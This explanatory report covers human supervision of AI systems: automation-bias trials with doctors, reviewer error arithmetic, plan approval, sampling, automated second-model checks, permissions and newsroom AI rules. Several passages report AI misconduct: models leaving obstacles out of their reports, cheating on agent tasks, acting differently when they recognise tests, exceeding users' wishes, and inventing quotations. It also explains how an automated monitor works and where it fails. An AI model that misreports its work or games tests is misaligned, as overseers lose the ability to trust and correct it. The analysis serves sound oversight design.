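*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had completed 20 hours of training that covered how to evaluate a model's output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations as well as their usual reference material. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. These doctors scored 73.3 percent for diagnostic reasoning, and the others scored 84.9 percent. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 points.

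The lower score averages three sound cases and three flawed ones. If the doctors did as well as the other group on the sound cases, they scored about 62 percent on the flawed ones (2 × 73.3 − 84.9). That is a serious loss, but the testers did much worse with dangerous commands. The doctors had more than twelve minutes per case and could look things up. The trial compared wrong advice with right advice, so it can't show how they would have done with no advice. Jabbour and colleagues (2023), whose study *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises, found that systematically biased recommendations did lower clinicians' accuracy, and that adding visual explanations did not remove the effect.

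In an experiment on pathology, the study of tissue samples, *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found that the AI's prediction influenced participants' final judgments more when they were under time pressure. More experienced participants relied on the AI less. This protects them from its mistakes, but the researchers warn that it may also lead them to ignore accurate advice.

Doctors in real clinics may be less suggestible than these experiments imply. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial in which some doctors saw patients with a chatbot's help and others without it. If the doctors with the chatbot had simply adopted its assessments, their clinical notes should have differed from their colleagues' notes, but software did little better than chance at telling the two sets apart. This is good evidence that the doctors didn't copy the chatbot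 wholesale, but weaker evidence that they caught its errors, since the notes would also look alike if they had paid it little attention.

### Whether a person and a model do better together

A reviewer who spoils some correct answers can leave the overall result worse than the model's own. If p is again the model's error rate, d the catch rate and s the share of correct answers that the reviewer spoils, review reduces the number of errors only if

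s(1 − p) < pd

If a model is wrong 10 percent of the time and a reviewer corrects half its mistakes, the review reduces total errors only if the reviewer wrongly changes fewer than 5.6 percent of the model's correct answers. If the model improves until it is wrong only 2 percent of the time, that limit falls to about 1 percent. A reviewer whose habits haven't changed can therefore start adding more errors than they remove.

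Doctors in a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues apparently made too little use of good advice. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that fifty doctors had an hour to work through up to six written cases, half with access to GPT-4 and half with only their usual resources. The median score was 76 percent with GPT-4 and 74 percent without it, a difference that chance could easily explain. The model working alone scored 16 points above the doctors who didn't have it. The doctors who had it could have done much better by copying its answers, though nobody should want them to do that with real patients.

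In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2023) tested how GPT-4 affected the work of 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. On 18 tasks that suited the model, such as developing ideas for a new product, consultants who had it finished 12 percent more tasks, worked about 25 percent faster and produced better work than those without it. Another task was a business problem that the model tended to get wrong, because details in the interview notes contradicted what the figures suggested. Consultants with the model were 19 percentage points less likely to solve this problem than those without it, even though they had the notes they needed to find the answer.

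*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pools 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people working with an AI system did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The combination tended to beat the better of the two when that was the person, and to fall short of it when that was the AI. Combinations also did worse at choosing between options than at creating something. Most of the systems were not modern language models, but the pattern fits the trials of doctors.

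Later results are more encouraging. *AI Consilium* cites two 2026 reviews that pooled trials of doctors using language models. Doctors did better with a model than without one on several measures of diagnosis. The size of the benefit varied widely, and the reviews found a substantial risk of bias, including a tendency to publish favourable results. Comparing doctors with and without a model shows what they gain from it, but not whether they improve on the model's own answers. A hospital that relies on doctors to catch the model's mistakes needs to compare doctors using the model with the model alone.

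### How supervision wears down the supervisor

Most of these experiments lasted an hour or two. A clerk who reviews quotations for years faces a problem that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial control rooms and aircraft. Designers automate what they can and leave the operator to monitor the machine and take over when it fails. But an operator who rarely controls the process loses the skill to do so, and is likely to have to take over when the process is difficult to control. Bainbridge also cited studies showing that even highly motivated people can't keep watching a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. She concluded that the most reliable systems might need the most investment in operator training.

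Evidence that AI causes such a loss of skill, or deskilling, is still thin. The best-known study is of image-recognition software, not a language model, that marks possible growths on the video during a colonoscopy. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies that experienced doctors at four Polish centres did without the software, before and after the centres introduced it. The share in which the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent. The doctors may have become used to the software pointing things out. But the study did not assign patients at random, so changes in workload or in the mix of patients could account for some of the drop.

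*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies Bainbridge's argument to agents and concludes that "oversight degrades the overseer". An agent's user is usually also its supervisor, and has to pursue their own goal while judging plans, commands and results that arrive faster than they can read them, so they take shortcuts. The paper cites research in which experienced programmers treated an agent's plan as a faithful account of what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. Other users took fluent writing or citations as a sign of accuracy. These shortcuts save effort and usually work, but they give the supervisor less practice at judging the work itself.

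They also describe a possible feedback loop. If tired supervisors approve whatever is short and confident, and developers train on those approvals, training will favour short, confident output. Such output is harder to question, and later supervisors will approve even more of it. This is plausible and resembles how human ratings can encourage sycophancy, but nobody has yet shown the whole loop occurring in a deployed agent.

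Their remedies cover both the software and the organisation. Developers can ask users to record their own view before seeing the agent's, group related actions so people judge them together, and ask for approval only when a decision needs judgment. Employers can schedule breaks, rotate people between tasks, and have them regularly do the work without AI to keep up their skills. The reviewer should know the subject and should not benefit from approving the output. At the shop, a salesperson on commission should therefore not review quotations for their own customers.

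Some of these measures have drawbacks. Tracking how long each person spends on a review can reveal fading attention, but Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that it is also workplace surveillance and that managers could use the data to judge performance. Early evidence suggests that users dislike systems designed to reduce their reliance on AI. A shop that makes its clerks price orders by hand one day a week also loses some of the benefit of having the model.

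Mitchell and colleagues reject the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they learned to judge search results. They argue that a search engine returns pages for a person to assess, whereas an agent acts while the person is still trying to follow its plan, and that agents are changing too fast for people to catch up. Their other evidence for lasting harm is weaker. It includes users' own accounts and early findings of lower brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, and neither shows that people become worse at catching an agent's errors.

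Mitchell and colleagues agree that better explanations and logs help, but argue that they won't solve the problem, because people seldom read explanations closely and may anchor on those too. No screen design will help a reviewer who is at the end of a long shift or doesn't understand the work. They also respond to the objection that supervision will become unnecessary once developers train models to share people's aims. They point out that nobody has yet shown this can be done, that much of the training would depend on ratings from the same tired reviewers, and that regulations require oversight now.

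If software blocks 89 percent of dangerous commands and an attentive person early in a session blocks about 17 percent, as in Anthropic's experiment, the money for the breaks and rotations that Mitchell and colleagues recommend might do more good spent on better software. They do recommend automated checks, but only for things that don't require judgment. The case for their remedies is therefore strongest where software can't yet judge the result, as with a recommendation to stop selling toasters. They haven't tested the whole package, so a firm that adopts it should measure whether its reviewers start to catch more errors.

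### Reports that leave out the obstacle

All of this assumes that the mistake is visible in what the reviewer reads. Suppose the shop's agent prepares the monthly sales report but can't open the file of returned goods. It calculates the totals without the returns and submits a report that doesn't mention the file. A clerk who reads every line carefully will find nothing wrong.

Current models sometimes fail to mention obstacles that blocked their work, such as a missing file. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI's November 2026 announcement of two new models, reports that in two tests they did this more often than the earlier GPT-6 Astra. They scored about the same as it on most other alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced the omissions. A company that uses the same models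 in its own software would have to write and test such instructions itself.

Reading the model's written reasoning may not help either. *why do models task game*, a post on the Alignment Forum, notes that when a model misrepresents its work, its reasoning often contains no plan to deceive anyone and typically just moves on to summarising what the model has done. Across many models, those that cheated more on agent tasks also tended to invent more answers to impossible questions, such as how to use a software tool that doesn't exist. The post treats this as weak evidence that both behaviours come from a shared tendency to produce something plausible when the truth would be "I couldn't do it".

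The remedy is to compare the report with a record that the agent didn't write. The software around the agent can log every file the agent tried to open and whether it succeeded, and a clerk who sees a failed attempt will know what to ask about. Mitchell and colleagues also suggest testing agents with jobs that can't be done, such as summarising a file that the testers have deleted. These tests may become less informative, because a model can behave differently when it recognises a test. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than its predecessor, and expects evaluations to become more misleading over time.

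### When review does work

People review best when they have few cases. The testers did best before the requests piled up, and Claude Code's users push back on plans far more than on commands. At 1,000 quotations a month, the unusual fifth comes to about ten per working day. A clerk could spend twenty minutes on each of these and still have more than half the day for other work, but couldn't spend that long on all fifty or so of the day's quotations.

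With ten cases, the clerk also has time to read the café's request and write down their own rough price before opening the model's version. If the two prices are far apart, the clerk has to look again, which makes them less likely to simply accept the model's figure. The clerk should have the current price list and the customer's original message to hand, because the model's explanation of its own price is not a separate source. The clerk also needs enough time to use them, and a target for quotations sent per hour takes that time away.

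Showing people where a model may be wrong seems to help them catch its errors. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 doctors diagnosed six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which contained planted errors in three of the cases. Half of the doctors also saw how accurate the model usually was on a standard test, along with a red, amber or green light for each recommendation, based on ratings from three language models of different families. They scored 7.6 points higher than the other doctors, though the true benefit could plausibly be anywhere from 1.4 to 13.9 points. The trial can't separate the effect of the lights from that of the accuracy figure. A green light on a wrong answer might make a doctor less careful than no light would, so an organisation that uses such signals should check how often they are wrong.

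An organisation can measure how well its reviewers catch mistakes by planting some. Mitchell and colleagues recommend this, and use misses as a cue for a break, a rotation or more training. The shop could slip 50 wrong quotations, similar to the model's real mistakes, into the clerk's normal work over a few months, with a safeguard to stop any the clerk approves from reaching a customer. If the clerk catches 20, the measured catch rate is 40 percent, but with so few trials the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 27 to 54 percent. A £6 review that guards against £500 mistakes breaks even at a catch rate of 30 percent, which is within that range, so the shop would have to plant more errors to know whether the clerk's checking was worth the money.

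## Ways to supervise a model without reading everything it does

A clerk who studies ten quotations a day can't also follow everything else the shop's agents do. The shop can direct the clerk's attention to certain points in the work, and it can stop some mistakes without involving a person. Each method misses different errors, so most organisations will need several.

### Approving a plan

Suppose the shop's owner asks an agent to clear out slow-selling stock. Before changing anything, the agent lists its steps: find every product that hasn't sold for six months, cut its price by 30 percent, and email last year's customers. The owner notices that this would discount the Christmas tins, which haven't sold because it is July. None of the work has started, so the owner can stop it without having to undo anything. Claude Code's plan mode works this way. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission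 mode*, the agent can read files in this mode, but the software blocks edits until the user approves a plan.

Plan approval mainly catches misunderstandings about the goal. Anthropic reports that Claude Code's users reject 39 percent of plans but only 3 percent of individual permission requests. A rejection doesn't always mean the agent made a mistake, since people often work out what they want only when they see a proposal. Even then, changing course is easier before the agent has done the work.

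A plan doesn't show how well the agent will carry it out. The owner could approve a sound plan, and the agent could still read the wrong column and discount the bestsellers. A bad plan can also look convincing. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), 248 people used an agent, built on a model from 2024 or earlier, for six simulated everyday tasks such as booking a flight. Taking part in the planning and execution helped them repair weak plans and fix errors. But plausible plans misled them into trusting the agent when it was wrong, and on some tasks their changes made the plan worse. An exploratory study, *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners* (2025), found signs that when the model revised its plan, people trusted the plan more but were no better at judging whether it was correct.

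### Watching and interrupting

Once the work starts, a supervisor can follow the agent's steps on a screen and interrupt if something looks wrong. This catches errors that a plan can't show, such as opening the wrong customer's file. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gives figures for how Claude Code's users move towards this arrangement. People with fewer than 50 sessions used fully automatic approval in about 20 percent of them, and by 750 sessions the share had passed 40 percent. Interruptions rose too, from about 5 percent of turns among people with around 10 sessions to about 9 percent among experienced users. (A turn lasts from the moment the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts.)

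Anthropic interprets the two trends together as a sign of active monitoring. That is plausible, but someone who approves every step can refuse a bad one without interrupting, so interruptions would probably rise with automatic approval even if experienced users were no more watchful. Experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks. Many interruptions have nothing to do with errors. Claude sorted a sample of 500,000 interruptions by cause. In 32 percent, the user supplied missing technical context or corrections, and 17 percent happened because the agent was slow, had hung or was doing too much. If the first share also holds for experienced users, they correct the agent in about 3 of every 100 turns, but nobody knows how many turns needed correcting.

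Watching a model can't prevent harm that happens faster than a person can react, as with PocketOS's nine-second deletion. Long jobs are also hard to watch. Half of all turns in Claude Code last less than about 45 seconds, but by January 2026 the longest 0.1% lasted more than 45 minutes, and few people will watch a screen for that long. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes an engineer at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, who runs three or four sessions at once and checks on them when he needs to. He once left an agent working from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. while he slept, and in the morning he checked the three code changes it had proposed.

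### Escalating doubtful cases

Escalation means passing a doubtful or important case to a person. It can follow a fixed rule, such as the £50 limit on refunds, or a low confidence score. Before Claude Code had an automated check, the Nuro engineer began building his own, in which a small model approved the routine 90 percent of actions and sent anything sensitive to a person.

The agent can also stop to consult the user. In the February study, Claude asked for clarification more often than people interrupted it. It asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Of its stops, 35 percent were to offer a choice between approaches and 11 percent were to seek approval for an action. Anthropic cautions that Claude may not stop at the right moments and may ask unnecessary questions.

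The clerk will never see an error the model makes confidently, because nothing signals doubt. If too many cases are escalated, the clerk may also approve them by habit. Tomašev and colleagues therefore suggest letting routine cases run without interruption and requiring the supervisor to give a reason for approving an uncertain one. They would also base the response to a failed step on whether it can be undone. If it can, the software can give the step to another agent automatically, but after a failure in important work that can't be undone, it should stop or call a person.

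### Checking a random sample

Checking a random sample of an agent's work is one of the few ways to find errors it made confidently, because the sample includes cases that raised no doubts. The supervisor sees the work after it is finished, so they usually can't prevent the mistakes in it, but they can stop the agent before it makes more.

Suppose the head of customer service checks 300 randomly chosen refunds and finds no errors. If the true error rate were 1 percent, the probability of this result would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 percent, and a higher error rate would make it even less likely. The shop can therefore be 95 percent confident that the rate is below about 1 percent. When n checks find no errors, this limit is roughly 3/n, so lowering it to 0.1 percent takes about 3,000 checks without an error. A single error among the 300 would raise the limit to about 1.6 percent.

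The calculation assumes that the checker finds every error. If they find only half, a clean sample means that the rate of errors they would notice is below 1 percent, but the true rate could be almost 2 percent. If they catch only 13.6 percent, as the testers who approved dangerous commands did, the true rate could be about 7 percent. The head of customer service should therefore check each sampled refund slowly against the original records, which is practical because the sample is so small.

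The work also has to stay the same. The count has to start again if the model or the returns policy changes, and it may have to during the Christmas rush, when customers send different kinds of claims.

Checking a small sample is a slow way to find a new fault. If an update makes the agent wrong in 2 percent of cases and a clerk checks 20 a day, the clerk has a 33 percent chance of seeing at least one mistake on the first day (1 − 0.98²⁰) and an 87 percent chance within five days. By then, at 5,000 requests a day, the agent has made about 500 mistakes. The shop can find expensive faults sooner by sampling large or unusual refunds more heavily, as long as it corrects for the uneven sampling when it estimates the overall error rate.

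### Automatic tests and a second model

An automatic test can check every case and stop the ones that fail, so people need to look only at the failures. But it catches only the errors its author thought of. For example, a rule that no refund may exceed the price paid will always block a £500 refund for a £40 kettle, but will allow a £40 refund to someone who didn't buy the kettle.

A second model can judge cases that no fixed rule covers. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains how Claude Code's automated check does this. Actions that only read or search go ahead without review by the second model. Edits inside the project folder do too, because programmers can review and reverse those edits. The second model judges most other actions before they run. It first gives a quick yes or no, and is told to block if in doubt. If it blocks, it reasons about the action more carefully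 before making a final decision. It sees the user's messages and the agent's commands but none of the agent's explanations, which might persuade it that a dangerous command was harmless. When it blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in one session, control returns to the user.

Anthropic tested the check on 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions and found that it wrongly blocked 0.4 percent of the harmless ones. It missed 17 percent of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone further than the user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from 8 to 30 percent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer had recognised that the action was dangerous but misjudged whether the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who asks an agent to clean up a proposed code change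 hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the change's history.

Willison accepts that automated review is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but points out that 11 percent of the dangerous commands in the tester experiment still got past it. Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. Vorwerck reports that about 10 percent of sessions at the software company Gusto since mid-May 2026 contained a block, and presents this as evidence that the check is useful. But with a false alarm rate of 0.4 percent, almost 10 percent of sessions with 25 harmless actions would contain a wrongful block. Gusto's figure therefore doesn't show how many of the blocks were justified.

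Anthropic's comparison of sessions flagged by its safety software also doesn't prove that automatic review is safer than manual approval. Serious unrequested harm appeared in 6.3 percent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those with automatic review, and the gap held at every level of severity the company tested. But nobody assigned users to a mode at random, and the percentages also depend on how many harmless sessions the software flagged. Suppose there were 10,000 sessions of each kind, and 63 of each ended in serious harm. If the software flagged 1,000 of the manual sessions and 2,625 of the automatic ones, including all the harmful ones, the percentages would be 6.3 and 2.4 even though the two modes were equally safe. The automated check may well have caused the real gap, but to find out, Anthropic would have to assign sessions to the two modes at random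 and count the harm in all of them.

### Why a second model may share the first one's mistakes

Developers train most models on much of the same text and with similar methods, so a reviewing model may have learned the same falsehood as the model it checks. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time, compared with the 33 percent expected if they had chosen at random among the three wrong answers. Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, but so did more accurate models from different companies, which suggests that better models won't remove the problem.

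Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a standard formula for how often two models miss the same error. Let p₁ and p₂ be the shares of false statements that each model accepts as true, and let ρ be the correlation between their mistakes, which is 0 if the mistakes are independent. The share of false statements that both accept is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

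Suppose the shop has 1,000 false statements, such as out-of-date prices, and the first model accepts 100 of them. The table shows how many of those 100 a second model also accepts. In the study, the correlation averaged 0.36 for pairs of models from the same family (models that share a developer and a basic design) and 0.26 for pairs from different families. The other inputs are invented.

| Second model | False statements it accepts | Correlation (ρ) | False statements both accept |
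| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Independent of the first | 50 | 0 | 5 |
| Same family | 50 | 0.36 | 29 |
| Different family | 50 | 0.26 | 22 |
| Different family, less accurate | 80 | 0.26 | 29 |

Choosing a model from a different family helps a little, but a modest loss of accuracy cancels the benefit. Gorbett and colleagues found something similar when they tested 15 openly available models by reading their internal activity. With one method, pairs of models from the same family both accepted 9.8 percent of false statements, while mixed pairs both accepted 8.9 percent. With another method, mixed pairs did slightly worse, at 8.9 percent compared with 8.4 percent for pairs from the same family.

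Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, are more positive about mixing families. They tested 37 models on nine sets of questions and found that checkers from another family improved results the most, while models checking their own work improved them the least. Their checkers judged newly generated answers, whereas in the other study both models judged the same ready-made statements. A checker from a different family therefore seems better than letting a model check itself, but the shop shouldn't expect it to remove most shared errors.

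Models can be very poor at checking their own work. In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had six small models answer questions about medical images and then judge their own answers. On average, the models accepted 71 percent of their wrong answers. The odds of a model accepting a wrong answer were between 2.3 and 8.5 times higher when it had produced the answer itself. When the models answered again without seeing their first answer, they made the same or a compatible error 79 percent of the time. Asking about one visible detail that would settle the matter worked better. Similarly, the shop could ask a checker what Monday's price list gives for this kettle, instead of asking whether the quotation is right.

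A checker can find the right fact and still draw the wrong conclusion. *Verification Beats Voting, If the Verifier Is Stronger* (2026) includes a problem in which Sara earns $4 for each lawn mowing after the first four. The checker quoted this condition word for word and then approved a solution that included pay for every mowing.

Adding more checkers helps less when they make the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, and compared their verdicts with the majority view of 100 people. The models' mistakes overlapped so much that their nine votes carried about as much information as two independent ones. When all nine agreed, they matched the human majority 90.9 percent of the time. People disagree about some of these sentences, so the models' errors are less clear-cut than errors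 in arithmetic. But Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, also found shared failures in mathematics. In June 2026, all 67 models in one test were wrong on the same 17 of 330 problems, or 5.2 percent, so no way of choosing among their answers could have solved those.

The random sample that a person checks should therefore include cases where the shop's models agree. Kim and colleagues also recommend testing each pairing of model and checker on cases with known answers. The shop could do this with the planted mistakes it uses to test its clerk.

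### Narrow permissions and reversible actions

A supervisor can set limits in advance on what an agent can do. These limits work even if no person or model notices a mistake, though the supervisor may see nothing while the agent works. In Claude Code, a rule that denies a command applies in every mode, even the one that skips nearly all other checks. Even after someone approves a command, a sandbox (a closed-off environment for running commands) restricts which files and networks the command can reach.

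The companies that Vorwerck describes combine such limits with the automated check. Engineers at Nuro block the most dangerous commands outright, including those that delete a folder and its contents. A manager at Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, doesn't let the check approve messages to other people. An engineer at Gusto verifies each step by hand when the work affects live systems.

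Permissions can also be temporary. For high-stakes work, Tomašev and colleagues recommend granting access only when a task needs it and only until the task ends. An agent that passes part of the job to another agent should grant only the access that part requires. An agent that confirms delivery addresses could then read one customer's record during one request. A key with those limits could not have deleted PocketOS's database.

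These limits don't prevent mistakes within the permitted range. An agent allowed to refund up to £20 can still refund £15 to the wrong person. When limits are too tight, people find ways to loosen them. In June 2026, almost half of the people who used Claude Code from the command line had written standing permissions for it, and Anthropic found that many of these permissions were broad enough to let the agent run practically any command without asking.

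Concentrating on actions that can't be undone may avoid some of this. In the February study, Claude judged that irreversible actions, such as emailing a customer, made up only 0.8 percent of the actions agents took through Anthropic's programming interface. An organisation that could identify these in advance would have to approve only 8 actions in every 1,000. But nearly half of the actions in the study came from software engineering, where much of the work is easy to undo. Most cases at a refund desk end with a payment or an email, so the shop would have far more to approve unless it delayed payments long enough for someone to cancel them.

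### Widening authority in stages

The shop knows least about an agent at the start, so it makes sense to give it little authority at first and extend that authority as the agent builds a good record. Tomašev and colleagues call this graduated authority. A new agent works under spending limits and compulsory oversight, and one with a good record works with little intervention. The shop might first have the agent draft refunds for a clerk to approve. Once someone had checked 300 random drafts without finding an error, the agent could pay refunds of up to £20 without approval. After 300 refunds at that level without an error, the limit could rise to £50.

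This exposes an agent's weaknesses while its mistakes still do little harm, but its record covers only the kind of work it has done. Tomašev and colleagues warn that an agent could build up a good reputation by accepting only simple, low-risk tasks. The shop's agent could end up with a similar record without choosing its tasks, because most refunds under £20 are simple. Handling three hundred of them correctly is little evidence that it can judge a £200 claim over disputed damage. While the agent pays small refunds on its own, the shop can also have it draft larger ones for a clerk. The shop then has a record of its work on larger claims before deciding whether to raise the limit.

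The record also covers only one model with one set of instructions, so a major change to either should move the agent back a stage until someone has checked a new sample. If the record suddenly gets worse, Tomašev and colleagues want software to withdraw the agent's access without waiting for a manager to notice.

The gradual rise in automatic approval among Claude Code's users resembles staged authority, but the figures don't show that these users checked a record first. Anthropic argues that models can handle more autonomy than people give them. Among its own staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. But Claude judged which tasks had succeeded, so a company with similar figures should have a person check a random sample of the successes before using them to extend an agent's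 authority.

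## Supervision in journalism

A news organisation publishes statements of fact under its own name, and a model's confident errors can reach thousands of readers before anybody notices. The organisation can correct a story later, but many readers of the first version will never see the correction. But reporters and editors already know how to check claims from unreliable sources, including language models.

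Many newsrooms now have rules for using models, but far from all do. In a late 2024 survey of 221 journalists in the Global South, about 80 percent said their newsroom had no AI policy. CNTI (2026), a research centre for news and technology, cites the survey but thinks the figure has almost certainly changed since.

### What newsrooms let models do

The Associated Press (AP), an American news agency, has expanded what it allows language models to do in stages. Barrett's *Standards around generative AI* set out the 2023 rules, which treated a model's output as unvetted source material that staff could not publish. *AP updates guidance on generative AI standards* describes a later revision that let a model translate AP's English stories into Spanish, with a member of the translation staff editing the result before customers received it.

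The standards AP (2026) released in July go further. According to MediaPost's *AP Revises Its AI Newsroom Guidelines* (2026), journalists may use AI for early research, transcription, translation, summaries, headlines, search optimisation, and help with grammar and spelling. AI may not replace original reporting, fact-checking, source verification or editorial judgement, and a journalist must review everything it produces.

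Other newsrooms have made different choices. *As AI reshapes newsrooms, leading media outlets are charting different paths* (2026) compares public documents from Reuters, the BBC and The Guardian up to 2025. It finds no single pattern and links the differences partly to how each organisation is funded. Still, most newsrooms let language models do more at the start of the work than at the end.

Finding material is the least controversial use of language models in journalism. In the *Columbia Journalism Review*'s *How to Develop AI Guidelines* (2026), Bloomberg's head of editorial standards says its journalists use AI to analyse large data sets and speed up research. If a model suggests a bad lead, a reporter may waste an hour, but readers don't see the mistake. Overlooking a good lead is a more awkward problem, because nobody may ever know the lead existed.

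Transcription is easy to check, because the reporter can play the recording again. Checking a translation takes an editor who reads both languages, and some faults are visible only across many translations. *From guidelines to architecture*, a Reuters Institute article that draws on interviews with 20 newsroom leaders, experts and academics, gives an example from James Fletcher, who leads the BBC's work on responsible AI. An editor can't tell from one translation whether a model uses male pronouns more often than female ones, but can tell from 10,000.

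A summary of a long document helps a reporter decide which pages to read, and a mistake in it does little harm if the reporter then reads those pages. But when a summary goes straight to readers, few will look at the original. The Daily Beast, an American news site, tried using AI to write 150-word summaries of news stories, and an error got past its safeguards, as Arana (2026) reports in *The Daily Beast's AI Could Crack Jokes. It Couldn't Check Facts*.

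Newsrooms have stricter rules for drafting. CJR found that most newsrooms with AI policies ban generative AI for writing and for creating images. Bloomberg's staff may not use it to write or edit a story from scratch. Axios, an American news company, does not create text with it but accepts suggestions for headlines and image descriptions, which reporters then edit. The Japanese daily Asahi Shimbun is more permissive. Its rules of 1 November 2026 divide AI use into supporting, organising and generating, according to Media Innovation's *朝日新聞、取材・報道でのAI利用指針を策定 生成関与時は読者に説明* (2026). The newspaper explains to readers when generation played a large part, and it does not use pictures or video that its reporters made with AI.

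Few newsrooms would let a model fact-check their stories. Axios has a tool called Axiomizer that suggests sharper sentences and tidier grammar, and its staff keep testing whether it can also check facts. So far it misses some errors and flags some correct statements as wrong. A tool like that could still be useful for raising extra questions, as long as nobody assumes that a story without flags has been checked.

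Almost every newsroom in the Reuters Institute's article relies mainly on human review before publication. Some add another layer of oversight. At Reuters, a committee under the editor-in-chief meets monthly to test AI tools against the agency's standards, and can switch a tool off if something goes wrong. At the BBC, the Editorial Policy unit sets the editorial principles, and Fletcher's team works to ensure that AI does not undermine them.

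### Public assistants and the news

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), one of the largest studies of how models handle news, tested public assistants rather than the tools that newsrooms use. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, ran the study with the BBC and 21 other broadcasters in 18 countries. In late May and early June 2025, they put questions about current affairs to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. All the broadcasters asked the same 30 questions, in 14 languages overall, and some added local questions, which produced over 3,000 answers. Journalists rated the answers for accuracy, sourcing and context, and for whether the assistant had separated opinion from fact or added opinions that its source did not contain.

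They found at least one significant problem in 45 percent of the answers to the shared questions. Serious sourcing problems, such as a cited page that didn't support the claim, affected 31 percent of answers, and 20 percent had major accuracy problems. Gemini's answers had a significant problem 76 percent of the time, mostly with sourcing, compared with 30 to 37 percent for the other three assistants. Without Gemini, the overall figure would be about 34 percent.

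The results also varied by question. 47 percent of answers about the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake had a significant problem other than sourcing, compared with 9 percent of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. The assistants tended to do poorly on stories that were still changing, which make up much of a newsroom's work. They refused to answer only 17 of 3,113 questions.

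The BBC had run a similar test some months earlier. Between the two rounds, the share of answers the BBC received that had a significant problem fell from 51 to 37 percent. In *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025), the EBU said it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis. Companies have replaced the models behind these assistants since mid-2025, so the figures are a poor guide to how often an assistant errs today.

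The study measured the error rate in answers that no journalist had reviewed before users saw them, so its results are even weaker evidence of how often a newspaper that uses a model misleads its readers. The raters also worked for broadcasters that compete with the assistants for an audience, which may have made them strict.

### Quotations that nobody gave

Checking quotations is a good way to test whether a newsroom's supervision works, because an editor can compare them word for word with a recording or document. Language models invent quotations for much the same reason that they invent people's birthdays.

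In May 2026 the Danish newspaper Berlingske quoted three experts in an article about a Danish Economic Council report on drinking water. A journalist at another paper, Information, couldn't find two of them, and the third was a real researcher who had never spoken to Berlingske. *Berlingske-journalist suspendert etter funn av oppdiktede sitater* (Aarli-Grøndalen, 2026) reports that the writer had used an internal AI tool in breach of Berlingske's guidelines. Berlingske did not allow AI to write its articles, and it required a journalist to rework whatever its AI tools produced. *Berlingske-ansat vender tilbage til arbejde efter opdigtede citater* (B.T., 2026) reports that the editor admitted the article had clearly broken both rules.

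A quotation from the council's report contained a less obvious error. The council had written that purification would have to become much cheaper before it was preferable to a ban, "despite uncertainty about both estimates". Berlingske's version, presented as a direct quotation, kept the conclusion but left out the uncertainty. An editor who knew the subject could have missed the error because the main point was right.

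Berlingske suspended the journalist and hired an outside consultant to check the journalist's other articles since January. The consultant found no more errors of this kind, only small mistakes, unrelated to AI, in four articles, and the journalist returned to work in June. The rules were sensible, but a writer can skip the reworking without leaving any sign in the text, and Berlingske found out only when another paper called.

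*AI journalism mistakes* (Tobitt, 2026) reports a different mistake, in which *The New York Times* printed a model's summary of the views of Pierre Poilievre, Canada's opposition leader, as a quotation from him. AP and others allow models to summarise, and the summary may have been fair, but it was false to present it as his own words. Reporters can avoid this by using a model's summary only to find the right passage, then copying the quotation from the original.

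Steven Rosenbaum's book *The Future of Truth*, which is partly about how AI misleads people, came out the same month as Berlingske's article with 26 quotations that didn't hold up. In *I wrote The Future of Truth and then found to my alarm*, Rosenbaum (2026) explains that he used AI to organise research, summarise documents and refine language. The book went through five rounds of editing and more than 4,000 tracked changes. Editors and proofreaders challenged citations and caught clumsy inventions, such as web addresses that led nowhere, but they missed some false quotations that read well. Five days after publication, a *New York Times* reporter asked for the source of one of them.

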